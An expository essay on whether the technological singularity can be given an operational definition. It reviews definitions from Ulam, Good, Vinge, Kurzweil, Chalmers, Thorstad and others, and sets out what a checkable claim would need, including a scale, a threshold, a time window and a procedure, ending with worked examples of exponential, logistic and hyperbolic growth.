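# Can the technological singularity be defined? What a checkable definition would have to contain

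## What people have meant by "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point or period at which technology changes human life so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to what follows. In most accounts, the cause is machines or technologically enhanced people far more intelligent than anyone alive today. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005. For decades, people discussed the singularity as a forecast. In 2026, prominent people said it had arrived and others said it had not, but they had no agreed way to determine who was right.

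An operational definition, which specifies what to measure, how to measure it and which result counts, would have helped them. Doctors have one for fever. They take the patient's temperature and count anything from, say, 38 degrees Celsius upwards. Two doctors may disagree about whether 38 is the right threshold, but they will agree on whether the patient has reached it. People have been defining the singularity for almost seventy years, and very few of their definitions are operational.

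### The early texts

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, as with 1/x when x is zero. The oldest text that writers on the subject usually cite, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), applies the word to history. In this obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life as people know it could not go on.

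Ulam's one sentence on the singularity summarizes a conversation with von Neumann. It gives no date and does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers presented it as more definite than it was. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, printed the words as von Neumann's own, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, called them a forecast.

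The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon lie far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

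Good's passage describes both a machine smarter than any person and a process in which each machine designs a better successor. Someone could in principle test for the machine in an afternoon, by comparing it with the cleverest people available, but would have to watch several generations of machines to see whether the process was happening. Good wrote that the machine would "unquestionably" lead to the process, and many later writers have used one word for both.

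Vinge first used "singularity" in this sense in an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. He gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. There he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

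Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking only of ordinary progress. He also called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which later writers call a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people cannot foresee events. He expected superhuman intelligence and the prediction horizon to arrive together, so he had no need to choose between the two descriptions. He also distinguished grades of superhuman intelligence. He called a mind that was like a human one but much faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that speed alone would achieve much in the end, since a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach one human insight.

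Unusually for this literature, Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress. Hardware did not level off on that schedule, which rules out the scenario as he described it. He did not discuss the possibility that hardware could keep improving without runaway growth in intelligence.

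### Kurzweil and the year 2045

Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He did not quantify "so rapid" or "so deep". He rejected the literal mathematical reading because growth rates would stay finite and would only look vertical to people without enhanced brains. He also disagreed with the stronger versions of Vinge's idea, holding that people can already say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

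The date rests on a calculation about hardware, reconstructed in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a group that studies AI forecasts. According to this reconstruction, in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines will then add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains. He does not count this as the Singularity, because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

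This calculation finally provides a quantity, a unit and a threshold. But as AI Impacts points out, it is unclear why the break should come at a billion times human capacity when it did not come at parity. The calculation also concerns the supply of hardware, whereas Kurzweil's definition concerns human life. Life could change beyond recognition long before manufacturers pass the billion mark, or could have changed rather little by the time they do. Kurzweil himself says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. When a character called Molly asks in one of his book's imaginary dialogues how she will recognise the Singularity, the author tells her that it is coming when she has a million e-mails in her in-box, and she replies that it sounds as though they are just about there.

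Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept the date of around 2045 and said the world was on schedule. His evidence was that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. But his definition now emphasized people merging with AI by adding layers of artificial neurons in the cloud to their brains. He called the word "singularity" a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend such a radical change. Cheaper computing is some evidence that the means of merging are arriving, but it doesn't measure how far the merging has progressed. In *The Prophet*, a New Republic reviewer called Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

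### Chalmers's levels

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to turn Good's reasoning into an argument that critics could attack premise by premise. He began by separating three uses of the word "singularity". The loose sense covers any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. The very strict sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. Chalmers chose a moderate sense, which is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

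Chalmers then defined three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In plain words, a superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest, stops capable systems from building their successors. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

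The levels make the claim much easier to discuss, but they require a scale that can compare the gap between a mouse and a person with the gap between a person and a machine, and nobody has one. Chalmers acknowledges assuming a measure of intelligence that applies to any system. He avoids the old dispute over whether the machine is conscious by stipulating that intelligence means outward behaviour. His timescales are also long enough that if AI++ followed AI+ after forty years of even progress, every premise would be true, yet few people would call that an explosion.

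*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), a computer scientist's reply to Chalmers, changes the labels, calling AI+ "super-intelligence" and AI++ "hyper-intelligent". A machine that reached only AI+ would therefore be superintelligent in Hutter's terms but not in Chalmers's. Hutter also defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, the strict sense that Chalmers had set aside.

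### Three schools and nine meanings

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mashed separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school expects greater-than-human minds to make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist, because people would have to be as smart as them to know what they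 will do. Good's intelligence explosion school starts from the feedback loop in which intelligence improves intelligence. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence appears.

Yudkowsky's main observation is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending the historical trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon claim that such predictions are impossible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim that progress should then outpace the old trend. The conflict matters for checking because the strong claims are the definite ones. A smooth curve through the year in which machines overtake people would count for the school that extrapolates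 the trend and against the other two.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature, including Yudkowsky's three. Some have little to do with intelligent machines. One is a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and another is the point when technological growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Sandberg also noted that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, so critics who dismiss the singularity because nothing physical can become infinite are mostly attacking a view with few or no defenders. Hyperbolic growth formulas, which reach infinity at a finite date, can still describe the years before that date. Even writers who agree on a meaning may differ on whether the change happens to one small group or the whole economy, and whether it takes hours or centuries.

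### Machines or enhanced people

Eden was more hopeful about finding a common core. He argued that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. He divided these accounts into two scenarios. In the first, software becomes superintelligent and people fear for their survival. In the second, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and they overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Kurzweil's account fits the second scenario, while Vinge had included both under "the singularity". Eden blamed much of the public confusion on journalists and critics who mix up the two scenarios.

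The two need different tests. Good's standard compares a machine with the cleverest people. If those people are themselves enhanced by machines, the standard changes, unless somebody keeps an unenhanced group for reference. It is also hard to say where enhancement begins. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. If that score were the threshold, enhanced people would probably have reached the singularity by then.

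Eden also distinguished both scenarios from the plots of *The Terminator*, in which a malevolent machine hunts people down, and *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human bodies for electricity. The film plots are tropes, recurring story patterns that anyone can use without making a checkable claim. A singularity hypothesis is a claim that some named quantity will grow at an accelerating rate until it ends or transforms human history as people have known it. Yudkowsky had also encountered the trope, as a report that some crazy nerds believe an "unspecified huge nerd thing" is going to happen.

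### An imagined history

Suppose that by 2035 AI systems do better research than any human in every field, and laboratories have given them nearly all the work. Suppose also that progress stays steady, because clinical trials still take as long to run and power stations as long to build, and the remaining problems get harder about as fast as the systems get better. Each year adds roughly as much new technology as the year before, and forecasters predict the next year's advances about as well as they did in 2015.

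Sandberg has a simple model of this kind, which he calls a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises by the same amount every year. At some point the lines cross. Onlookers may be startled, since they barely notice differences between machines that are all much duller than a person, but nothing has accelerated. Sandberg's nine meanings give these verdicts on the imagined history:

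| Meaning | What has to happen | Does the history qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of the next | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence exists | Yes |
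| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | No |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the old | Arguably |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth turns from speeding up to slowing down | No |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinitely fast in finite time | No |

The answer in the top row depends on what "steady" means. If technology had grown by the same percentage every year, instead of the same amount, the growth would have been exponential and the history would have qualified. The whole industrial era would then qualify too, since Sandberg reports an analysis by the economist Robin Hanson in which the industrial economy grows exponentially, doubling every 6.3 years. The "yes" also depends on requiring only that the machines be smarter than people. If they have to be far smarter,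 as in Chalmers's AI++, the history doesn't include enough detail to tell whether it qualifies.

The older texts conflict in the same way, sometimes within a page. Good's ultraintelligent machine may well exist in this world, but the intelligence explosion he predicted has not followed. Vinge would find the essence of the Singularity present, though nobody has had to discard a model. Chalmers would find his AI+, but not a singularity in the sense he chose. On Kurzweil's 2005 definition, no singularity has happened because the pace of change has not altered, although the factories might have passed his hardware threshold.

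Hanson might object that such a history could not occur. In another of his models, which Sandberg also describes, machines that can replace human workers raise economic growth at least tenfold, and the economy doubles in months. His prediction may be right, but people can only discover that a prediction has failed if their definition also covers the histories they think unlikely.

In the opposite case, technology advances faster every year until daily life is unrecognisable, but no mind is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. This would satisfy Kurzweil's 2005 definition. Vinge considered something close to this in 1993 and did not call it a singularity. He wrote that without superhuman intelligence, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

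## What a definition must contain before the claim can be checked

The nine verdicts on the imagined history differ because each meaning concerns something different, such as the pace of technology, the intelligence of machines or the success of forecasters. Anyone checking a claim about the singularity therefore has to ask what will grow, how, and what that growth will do to human history.

In the opening chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book of essays by advocates and critics, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) note that writers disagree about the singularity's causes, consequences and date. They found two notions common to all the accounts: acceleration, in which some quantity grows faster and faster, and discontinuity, a turning point in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) counts the quantity as a third component, separate from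 its accelerating growth and the resulting break in history.

Listing the quantity as a separate requirement helps because writers have chosen such different ones. Eden and colleagues list computations per second per dollar, economic output and several others. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed the amount of coal that society burns. He later worked out a formula for the length of successive phases of history, which put the singularity at about 2025. That year has passed, and statisticians have a good idea of how much coal the world burned in it, but nobody can look up whether history has passed through the stage that Adams called the Ethereal Phase.

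Eden and colleagues wanted researchers to restate the idea of the singularity as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They asked possible contributors fifteen questions, including whether and how anyone could refute or corroborate the claim. Their own two conditions only help decide whether a manuscript is about the singularity at all. Nobody can check those conditions against the world until someone specifies the quantity and the turning point.

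In his 2016 report, Eden added superintelligence to the 2012 chapter's conditions of acceleration and discontinuity. He explains in a footnote that the chapter left it out because it was taken as implied. A world transformed by accelerating technology, but without any superhuman mind, would therefore meet the 2012 conditions but not the 2016 ones.

The newer version still doesn't settle which quantity has to accelerate, since Eden again lists computing power, economic growth and energy alongside intelligence. Someone could point to acceleration in economic statistics and to a superintelligent machine that had little to do with it. Eden also describes superintelligence as the level at which traditional measures such as IQ tests become meaningless, which makes it hard to detect with those measures. Even a pocket calculator can get a perfect score on an arithmetic exam, so a perfect score shows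 only that the test was too easy for the machine.

Discontinuity raises a different problem, because two people could agree about every machine and every measurement and still disagree about whether a singularity had happened. According to Eden, for example, the physicist Eric Chaisson, whose essay appears in the 2012 book, accepts acceleration and superintelligence and rejects only the discontinuity. On a cosmic scale, Chaisson sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier increases in complexity.

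### Thorstad's stricter version

Thorstad doubts that AI will grow as fast as the singularity hypothesis requires. He had to state the hypothesis precisely before he could argue against it, and his statement is among the most careful in the literature.

The quantity he considers is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a clear concept and applies to machines. He leaves the scale open, mentioning one proposal that measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills and inviting readers to use another measure if they prefer. He thinks a clearer notion of intelligence is needed when someone claims, for example, that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years.

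On growth he is more exact. People can measure growth in absolute terms, as the number of units added, or in relative terms, as a percentage of what was already there. The choice decides what counts as acceleration, as these made-up figures for four successive years show:

| Kind of growth | Values | Units added each year | Percentage growth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 100, 50, 33 |
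| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Faster than exponential | 1, 2, 6, 24 | 1, 4, 18 | 100, 200, 300 |

Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because each year adds more units than the last, but its percentage rate is constant. Economists and most other people quote growth rates as percentages, and by that measure a quantity that doubles every two years for a century never accelerates. Two people could therefore look at the same century of doublings and disagree about whether it confirmed or refuted the hypothesis.

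Thorstad adds that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take 20 years. He reports that most authors have meant something faster, usually hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling times themselves shrink. But his own summary of the hypothesis allows either exponential or hyperbolic growth, so even his version leaves open whether the acceleration must be absolute or relative.

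He also requires the growth to be sustained, and illustrates this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, researchers published a formula under which the population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Someone who checked only for acceleration in 1960 would have found it and wrongly expected it to continue.

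Thorstad measures "sustained" growth by how far intelligence rises, not by how long the rise lasts. Growth must stay fast while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A thousandfold rise would therefore count as sustained even if it took only a week. This removes the apparent conflict between the hypothesis's claims that machines will pull ahead quickly and that their growth will be prolonged. But it assumes that people can tell when one machine is a thousand times as intelligent as another, which no IQ test allows.

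Finally, a definition must specify the size of the break. Thorstad collects what advocates have said about it. They say machines might be able to copy every living person into digital form if things go well, or make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will if things go badly. Most advocates imagine a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. One pair of authors requires at least two or three orders of magnitude, and Chalmers requires a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

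This is much better than "a turning point in history" because it excludes a lot. A machine that replaced most office workers would change many lives without coming near Thorstad's break. But he words the break differently in his introduction and summary. In the introduction, it is the point beyond which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. In the summary, the agents have human destiny firmly under their control. If people kept tight control of extremely powerful machines, the introduction's condition might hold, but the summary's would not. It would also be hard to establish that a machine could wipe out humanity at will if it never tried.

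### Six things that checking requires

A writer can fill in all three components and still leave other people with nothing to look up. To turn a singularity hypothesis into a claim that people can check, its author has to supply six further things:

1. A scale, so that people can give the quantity a number or at least rank one case above another. Computations per second per dollar has a scale. The depth of a change in human life does not. For a yes-or-no event, such as a machine winning a particular contest, a clear description of the event is enough.
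2. A threshold on that scale, chosen before the results come in. Kurzweil's billion times the capacity of all human brains is an example.
3. A time window. With a closing date, opponents know when to settle their dispute. Without one, a believer can always answer "not yet". A claim about growth also needs a stated interval over which people will measure the growth.
4. A procedure that two opponents would both accept. They have to agree in advance who measures, with what instrument, and who decides a close case.
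5. A result that would count as failure.
6. Terms that are clearer than the word "singularity" itself.

Many predictions come with conditions, so a prediction may not have failed even if its closing date passes and nothing has happened. Chalmers's premises, for example, apply only if no war, ban or similar obstacle gets in the way. The condition is reasonable. An engineer who says that a bridge will last a century doesn't mean that it will survive a bombing. But if the list of obstacles is open-ended, an advocate can explain away any failure, so the conditions need to be as checkable as the prediction.

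In 1998 Vinge described how the singularity might fail to happen. He imagined that it was 2050, that no machine had ever matched a human mind, and that analysts were explaining why this had been obvious all along. He gave them a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible performance of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each tenfold improvement in computers would then bring only a fixed improvement in what software could do. Vinge noted that he had given no quantitative meaning to the effectiveness of a software system. Without a way to measure it, the failure he described could not be observed.

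Undefined terms are the easiest fault to miss because the words are familiar. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his original article, Chalmers defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", with each generation of systems creating more intelligent ones. He described superintelligence as intelligence far greater than human levels. Philosophers can argue about this definition as it stands, but two people who wanted to bet on it would first have to agree on what "rapid", "intelligence" and "far greater" mean, and they might not manage to.

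### A clairvoyant who refuses to interpret

Forecasters can quickly find such gaps with what they call the clairvoyance test. They imagine someone who knows every future fact, including every measurement, newspaper report and private conversation, but will not interpret a question for them. The question passes if this person could answer yes or no without asking what they meant.

The question "Will a machine be world chess champion in 2035?" nearly passes the test, although the clairvoyant might ask which body awards the title. "Will technology transform human life irreversibly by 2045?" fails because the clairvoyant could describe how people in 2045 work, travel, fall ill and bring up their children, and would still have to ask how much change counts as a transformation. The dispute between Chaisson and a believer also fails, since both could hear the whole future described and keep their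 positions.

The forecasting site Metaculus scores its users on their predictions, so its questions need criteria that can be checked. One question asked when the first "weakly general" AI system would be publicly announced. That phrase alone was too vague to score, so the question required a single system to do four things. It had to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, answer at least 90% of a set of questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and match the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission exam. It also had to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Finally, the system had to be unified enough to explain its answers, which ruled out a bundle of four separate programs.

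A clairvoyant could easily answer that question. Ordinary people might find it harder, because the Turing test criterion referred to the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a discontinued contest, and they would have to decide whether another test was close enough. Even a careful procedure can go out of date when the question stays open for years.

The criteria also have a drawback. Few people would have said beforehand that general intelligence consists of working out what pronouns refer to, doing school mathematics, holding a conversation and playing one old video game. A sceptic might agree that a system had done all four and still deny that it was general in any sense that mattered. The dispute would then be about whether Metaculus had chosen the right definition, which is a better argument to have than one about whether the system had done the four things. A definition that meets the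 six requirements can be checked, but it may not capture what people care about.

The clairvoyance test is also easier to pass than the full list. Suppose someone predicts that a laboratory will build a machine by 2030 that is superhuman on an agreed exam, and will keep it secret forever. The clairvoyant would know whether the prediction came true, but nobody else would, so opponents also need a procedure they can carry out themselves.

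### Missing criteria and vague borders

In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist deBoer argues that nobody has supplied criteria for the singularity. He says people usually describe it as the point where AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself at an exponential rate, but they have no test for when that is happening or has happened. No one can therefore declare a prediction wrong. He adds that the vagueness is useful to journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price.

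DeBoer is right about how most people use the word, but he overstates his case. Vinge gave a range of dates, and Kurzweil gave a figure for hardware. Neither supplied everything on the list, but each was specific enough to be shown at least partly wrong. DeBoer also moves from saying that nobody has defined the singularity to saying that it cannot be defined, and in his title he goes further and claims that people have no reason to believe it can happen. Each of those steps needs its own argument. Without criteria, people can't check whether a prediction has come true, but the lack of criteria is not evidence about what machines will do.

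An advocate might answer deBoer by pointing to the Industrial Revolution. Some historians date its start in Britain to around 1760 and others to the 1780s, and they disagree as much about when it ended. It was still real, and people discuss it without an agreed starting date. Perhaps people who demand a threshold for the singularity are asking for more precision than any great change in history has had.

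The comparison does show that a vague border is harmless. Historians disagree about the start date, but they agree that Britain had not industrialized in 1700 and had by 1900. They also broadly agree on what to look at, such as coal and iron output, the number of factory workers and the share of the population living in towns. If they adopted one level of coal output as the official starting point, some would think it a few decades too early or too late, but little else would change.

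A border is vague when people agree on the clear cases and on what to measure. Most people who disagree about the singularity agree on neither, so they have no common criterion. The imagined history of 2035 is a clear case under most of Sandberg's nine meanings, but whether it counts as a singularity depends on the meaning. It counts under the emergence of superintelligence, because it has superhuman researchers, and does not count under the intelligence explosion, because its progress is steady. More facts about that world or a compromise on dates would not bring people who use these two meanings closer to agreement, because they are looking at different quantities.

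Once people agree on a quantity, they can easily deal with a vague border by choosing two values. One is low enough that everyone accepts the change hasn't happened below it, and the other is high enough that everyone accepts it has happened above it. Anything in between counts as undecided. Doctors could do the same with fever by calling 37°C normal and 39°C a fever, and treating temperatures in between as undecided.

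People named the Industrial Revolution when it was already well under way, and later historians worked out which measurements mattered by looking back over the results. Forecasters of a singularity can't look back at its results. The history of industry therefore supports the view that a singularity could be real even though nobody today can define it properly, but it doesn't support predictions that one will come by a certain year, or claims made in the middle of events that it has already arrived.

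### An event or a period

Eden and colleagues asked contributors whether the singularity is a sudden discontinuity, like water freezing, or a drawn-out process, like the "waves" of social change in Alvin Toffler's books. Some authors describe a "hard takeoff" that lasts a few hours, and others describe changes that take years or decades.

To check that an event has happened, people need to observe that the quantity was below the threshold on one date and above it on a later one. For a period, someone must also specify what starts it, how long it must last and what would end it. Economists do this for recessions. A common rule of thumb is that an economy is in recession once its output has fallen for two quarters in a row, so one bad month doesn't count. In the United States, a committee of economists sets the official dates, often many months after the recession began. The start and end of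 a recession are imprecise, but people can still be wrong about whether they are in one.

Claims that the singularity "has begun" usually come without such rules. If the singularity is a period of unstated length, a year with few advances doesn't refute the claim, because the speaker can say that the process has only just started. Major advances in a single year also do little to support it, since the process may still stop.

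Acceleration can only be measured over a period, even by people who think of the singularity as an instant. An observer needs two readings to calculate a growth rate and at least three to tell whether that rate has risen. If a machine's score goes from 100 to 110 and then to 132, its growth has risen from 10% to 20%. With noisy measurements, three readings prove very little, and if the growth must also be sustained, the observer has to wait for many more. Anyone who claims that a singularity defined by acceleration happened last week is therefore extrapolating or using another definition.

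### Unpredictable to whom, about what, how far ahead

Vinge's prediction horizon is harder to fit to the list than anything so far, because it describes people's ignorance rather than a property of machines. The economist Hanson thought the idea had lacked close examination because conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely stayed on one topic long enough to criticise it. In 1998, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on the concept. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on a mailing list.

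The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate claims in Vinge's writing: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that the future becomes unpredictable. He asked what people should say if the first two came true but the future stayed predictable. They could say that no singularity had happened, or that one had happened and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted it answered so that people would stop talking past one another.

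Bostrom also objected to making unpredictability part of the definition. Taken literally, Vinge's claim was that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, which is much stronger than saying that nobody knows anything about it yet. Bostrom thought some forecasts were already possible. For example, superintelligent beings would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and they would have the values their makers gave them if those makers avoided serious mistakes. Nobody can check these forecasts today, and they may be wrong, but a single successful forecast would refute the literal claim. Failed forecasts could never prove it, because a better method might have succeeded.

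Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also took part, pointed out that predictability comes in degrees. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By prediction, Nielsen meant having grounds to think some futures more likely than others. He expected that some prediction of this kind would still be possible after any singularity, since even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and could not send signals faster than light.

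Vinge conceded a good deal and restated his position as two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years if technical progress continued, and its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that people could understand higher minds at least in general terms, although he still intuitively favoured the stronger claim. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the new wording hard to object to. Before the two weeks were over, Hanson had also conceded that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a debate focused.

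The milder claim is easier to believe but harder to check, because Vinge didn't say how much less understandable the new advances would have to be, or to whom. A physicist of 1890 would have found much of the physics of 1930 qualitatively less understandable than anything before it. Vinge's wording also replaces prediction with understanding, which needs a different test. People can understand how a lottery works without being able to predict the winning numbers. A prediction has to be made before the event, while someone trying to understand the event can study it afterwards and ask questions.

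Vinge was more helpful when he listed symptoms to watch for. One was lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries. Another was that the most effective research organizations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. He also expected engineers to build the largest systems by non-deterministic, almost biological methods, and thought that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful ones might be best described in animal terms. Governments already collect unemployment figures. The third symptom has arguably appeared, since developers now train their most capable AI systems instead of writing out every rule. But Vinge offered the symptoms as signs of a trend and set no thresholds for them, and all three could appear decades before a singularity or without one.

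An older difficulty with horizons is that people seem to have crossed many already. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reports a suggestion that life with the internet and mobile phones is beyond anything past versions of our culture could have predicted, so some version of the singularity has already happened. Alexander Chislenko made a similar point in the 1998 discussion. He preferred the word "horizon" because it implies an observer, and he thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, since they had never understood where their civilization was going.

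Vinge could answer that people used to be able to predict much further ahead. Someone in 1800 could not have described the year 2000 but could have made a decent guess about 1810. This answer works only if he specifies how far ahead people must be able to predict. In the ways that interest him, the future has probably always been unpredictable two centuries ahead and may never be unpredictable two minutes ahead. If he doesn't specify the distance, anyone can place the singularity in any century they choose.

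Weather forecasters have a prediction horizon that can be checked. They compare each forecast with the average weather for that place and date. Their forecasts are clearly better than the average for the first several days, and hardly any better beyond about two weeks. Forecasters can therefore specify to whom the weather is unpredictable (people using the best available models), about what (conditions in one place on one day), and how far ahead. They have a scale, a threshold and a procedure, and their estimate of the horizon would be proved wrong if a better model clearly beat the average further ahead.

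One could define Vinge's horizon in the same way. Before the singularity is due, his supporters and critics would agree on several hundred questions about the economy, science, politics and daily life, each of which passes the clairvoyance test. They would also agree on a group of forecasters and a simple baseline, such as the assumption that recent trends will continue. Suppose the forecasters usually beat the baseline on questions five years ahead. The claim might then be that by some date they will fail to beat it even six months ahead, and will keep failing for three years. If they continued to beat it as before, the claim would have failed.

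Critics and supporters would argue mostly about which forecasting questions to include. A critic would want questions about the time of sunrise and the boiling point of water, which a superintelligence is unlikely to change. A supporter would want questions about what future machines will discover, although people have never been good at predicting discoveries. They would have to agree on the list before either knew the results, and they would have to wait five years to score a five-year forecast.

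Even then, forecasters might start to fail for reasons unrelated to machines. A world war or a pandemic can ruin economic forecasts within weeks, and Vinge would not have called either one the singularity. His supporters would have to show that superhuman minds caused the failures, which would require a separate test for superhuman minds.

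## Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date

The one exact meaning of "singularity" comes from mathematics. Some formulas for growth pass every finite number before a certain date and have no value on that date. Anyone who has the formula and a starting value can calculate the date. Hutter adopted this meaning, and Chalmers set it aside. Several proposed dates for a singularity come from such formulas.

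### Three growth laws

How fast a quantity grows often depends on how large it already is. In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the size: dx/dt = kx, where dx/dt is the amount x gains per year at a given moment. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, x grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously. It doubles every 6.9 years and reaches about 2.7 after ten years. It never stops growing, but it has a finite value on every date.

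Logistic growth has a ceiling. A population of bacteria in a dish grows almost exponentially at first, grows fastest when it reaches half the number the dish can support, and then levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx². When x doubles, it gains four times as much per year, so its percentage growth rate doubles.

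Dividing both sides of this equation by x² gives (1/x²)(dx/dt) = k. The left side is the rate at which −1/x rises, so 1/x falls by k every year. If x starts at 1 and k is again 0.1 per year, then after t years 1/x = 1 − 0.1t, so x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The value of 1/x reaches one half at year 5, one quarter at year 7.5 and one eighth at year 8.75, so x has doubled again by each of those dates. At year 10, 1/x reaches zero and x has no value.

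All three quantities in this table start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year:

| Year | Logistic, with a ceiling of 10 | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | no value |
| 50 | 9.7 | 148 | −0.25 |

After year 10 the hyperbolic formula gives negative numbers, which no population or computer speed can have. A ceiling is also hard to recognise in advance. The first two columns differ by less than a tenth over the first ten years, so someone with slightly noisy measurements could not tell them apart.

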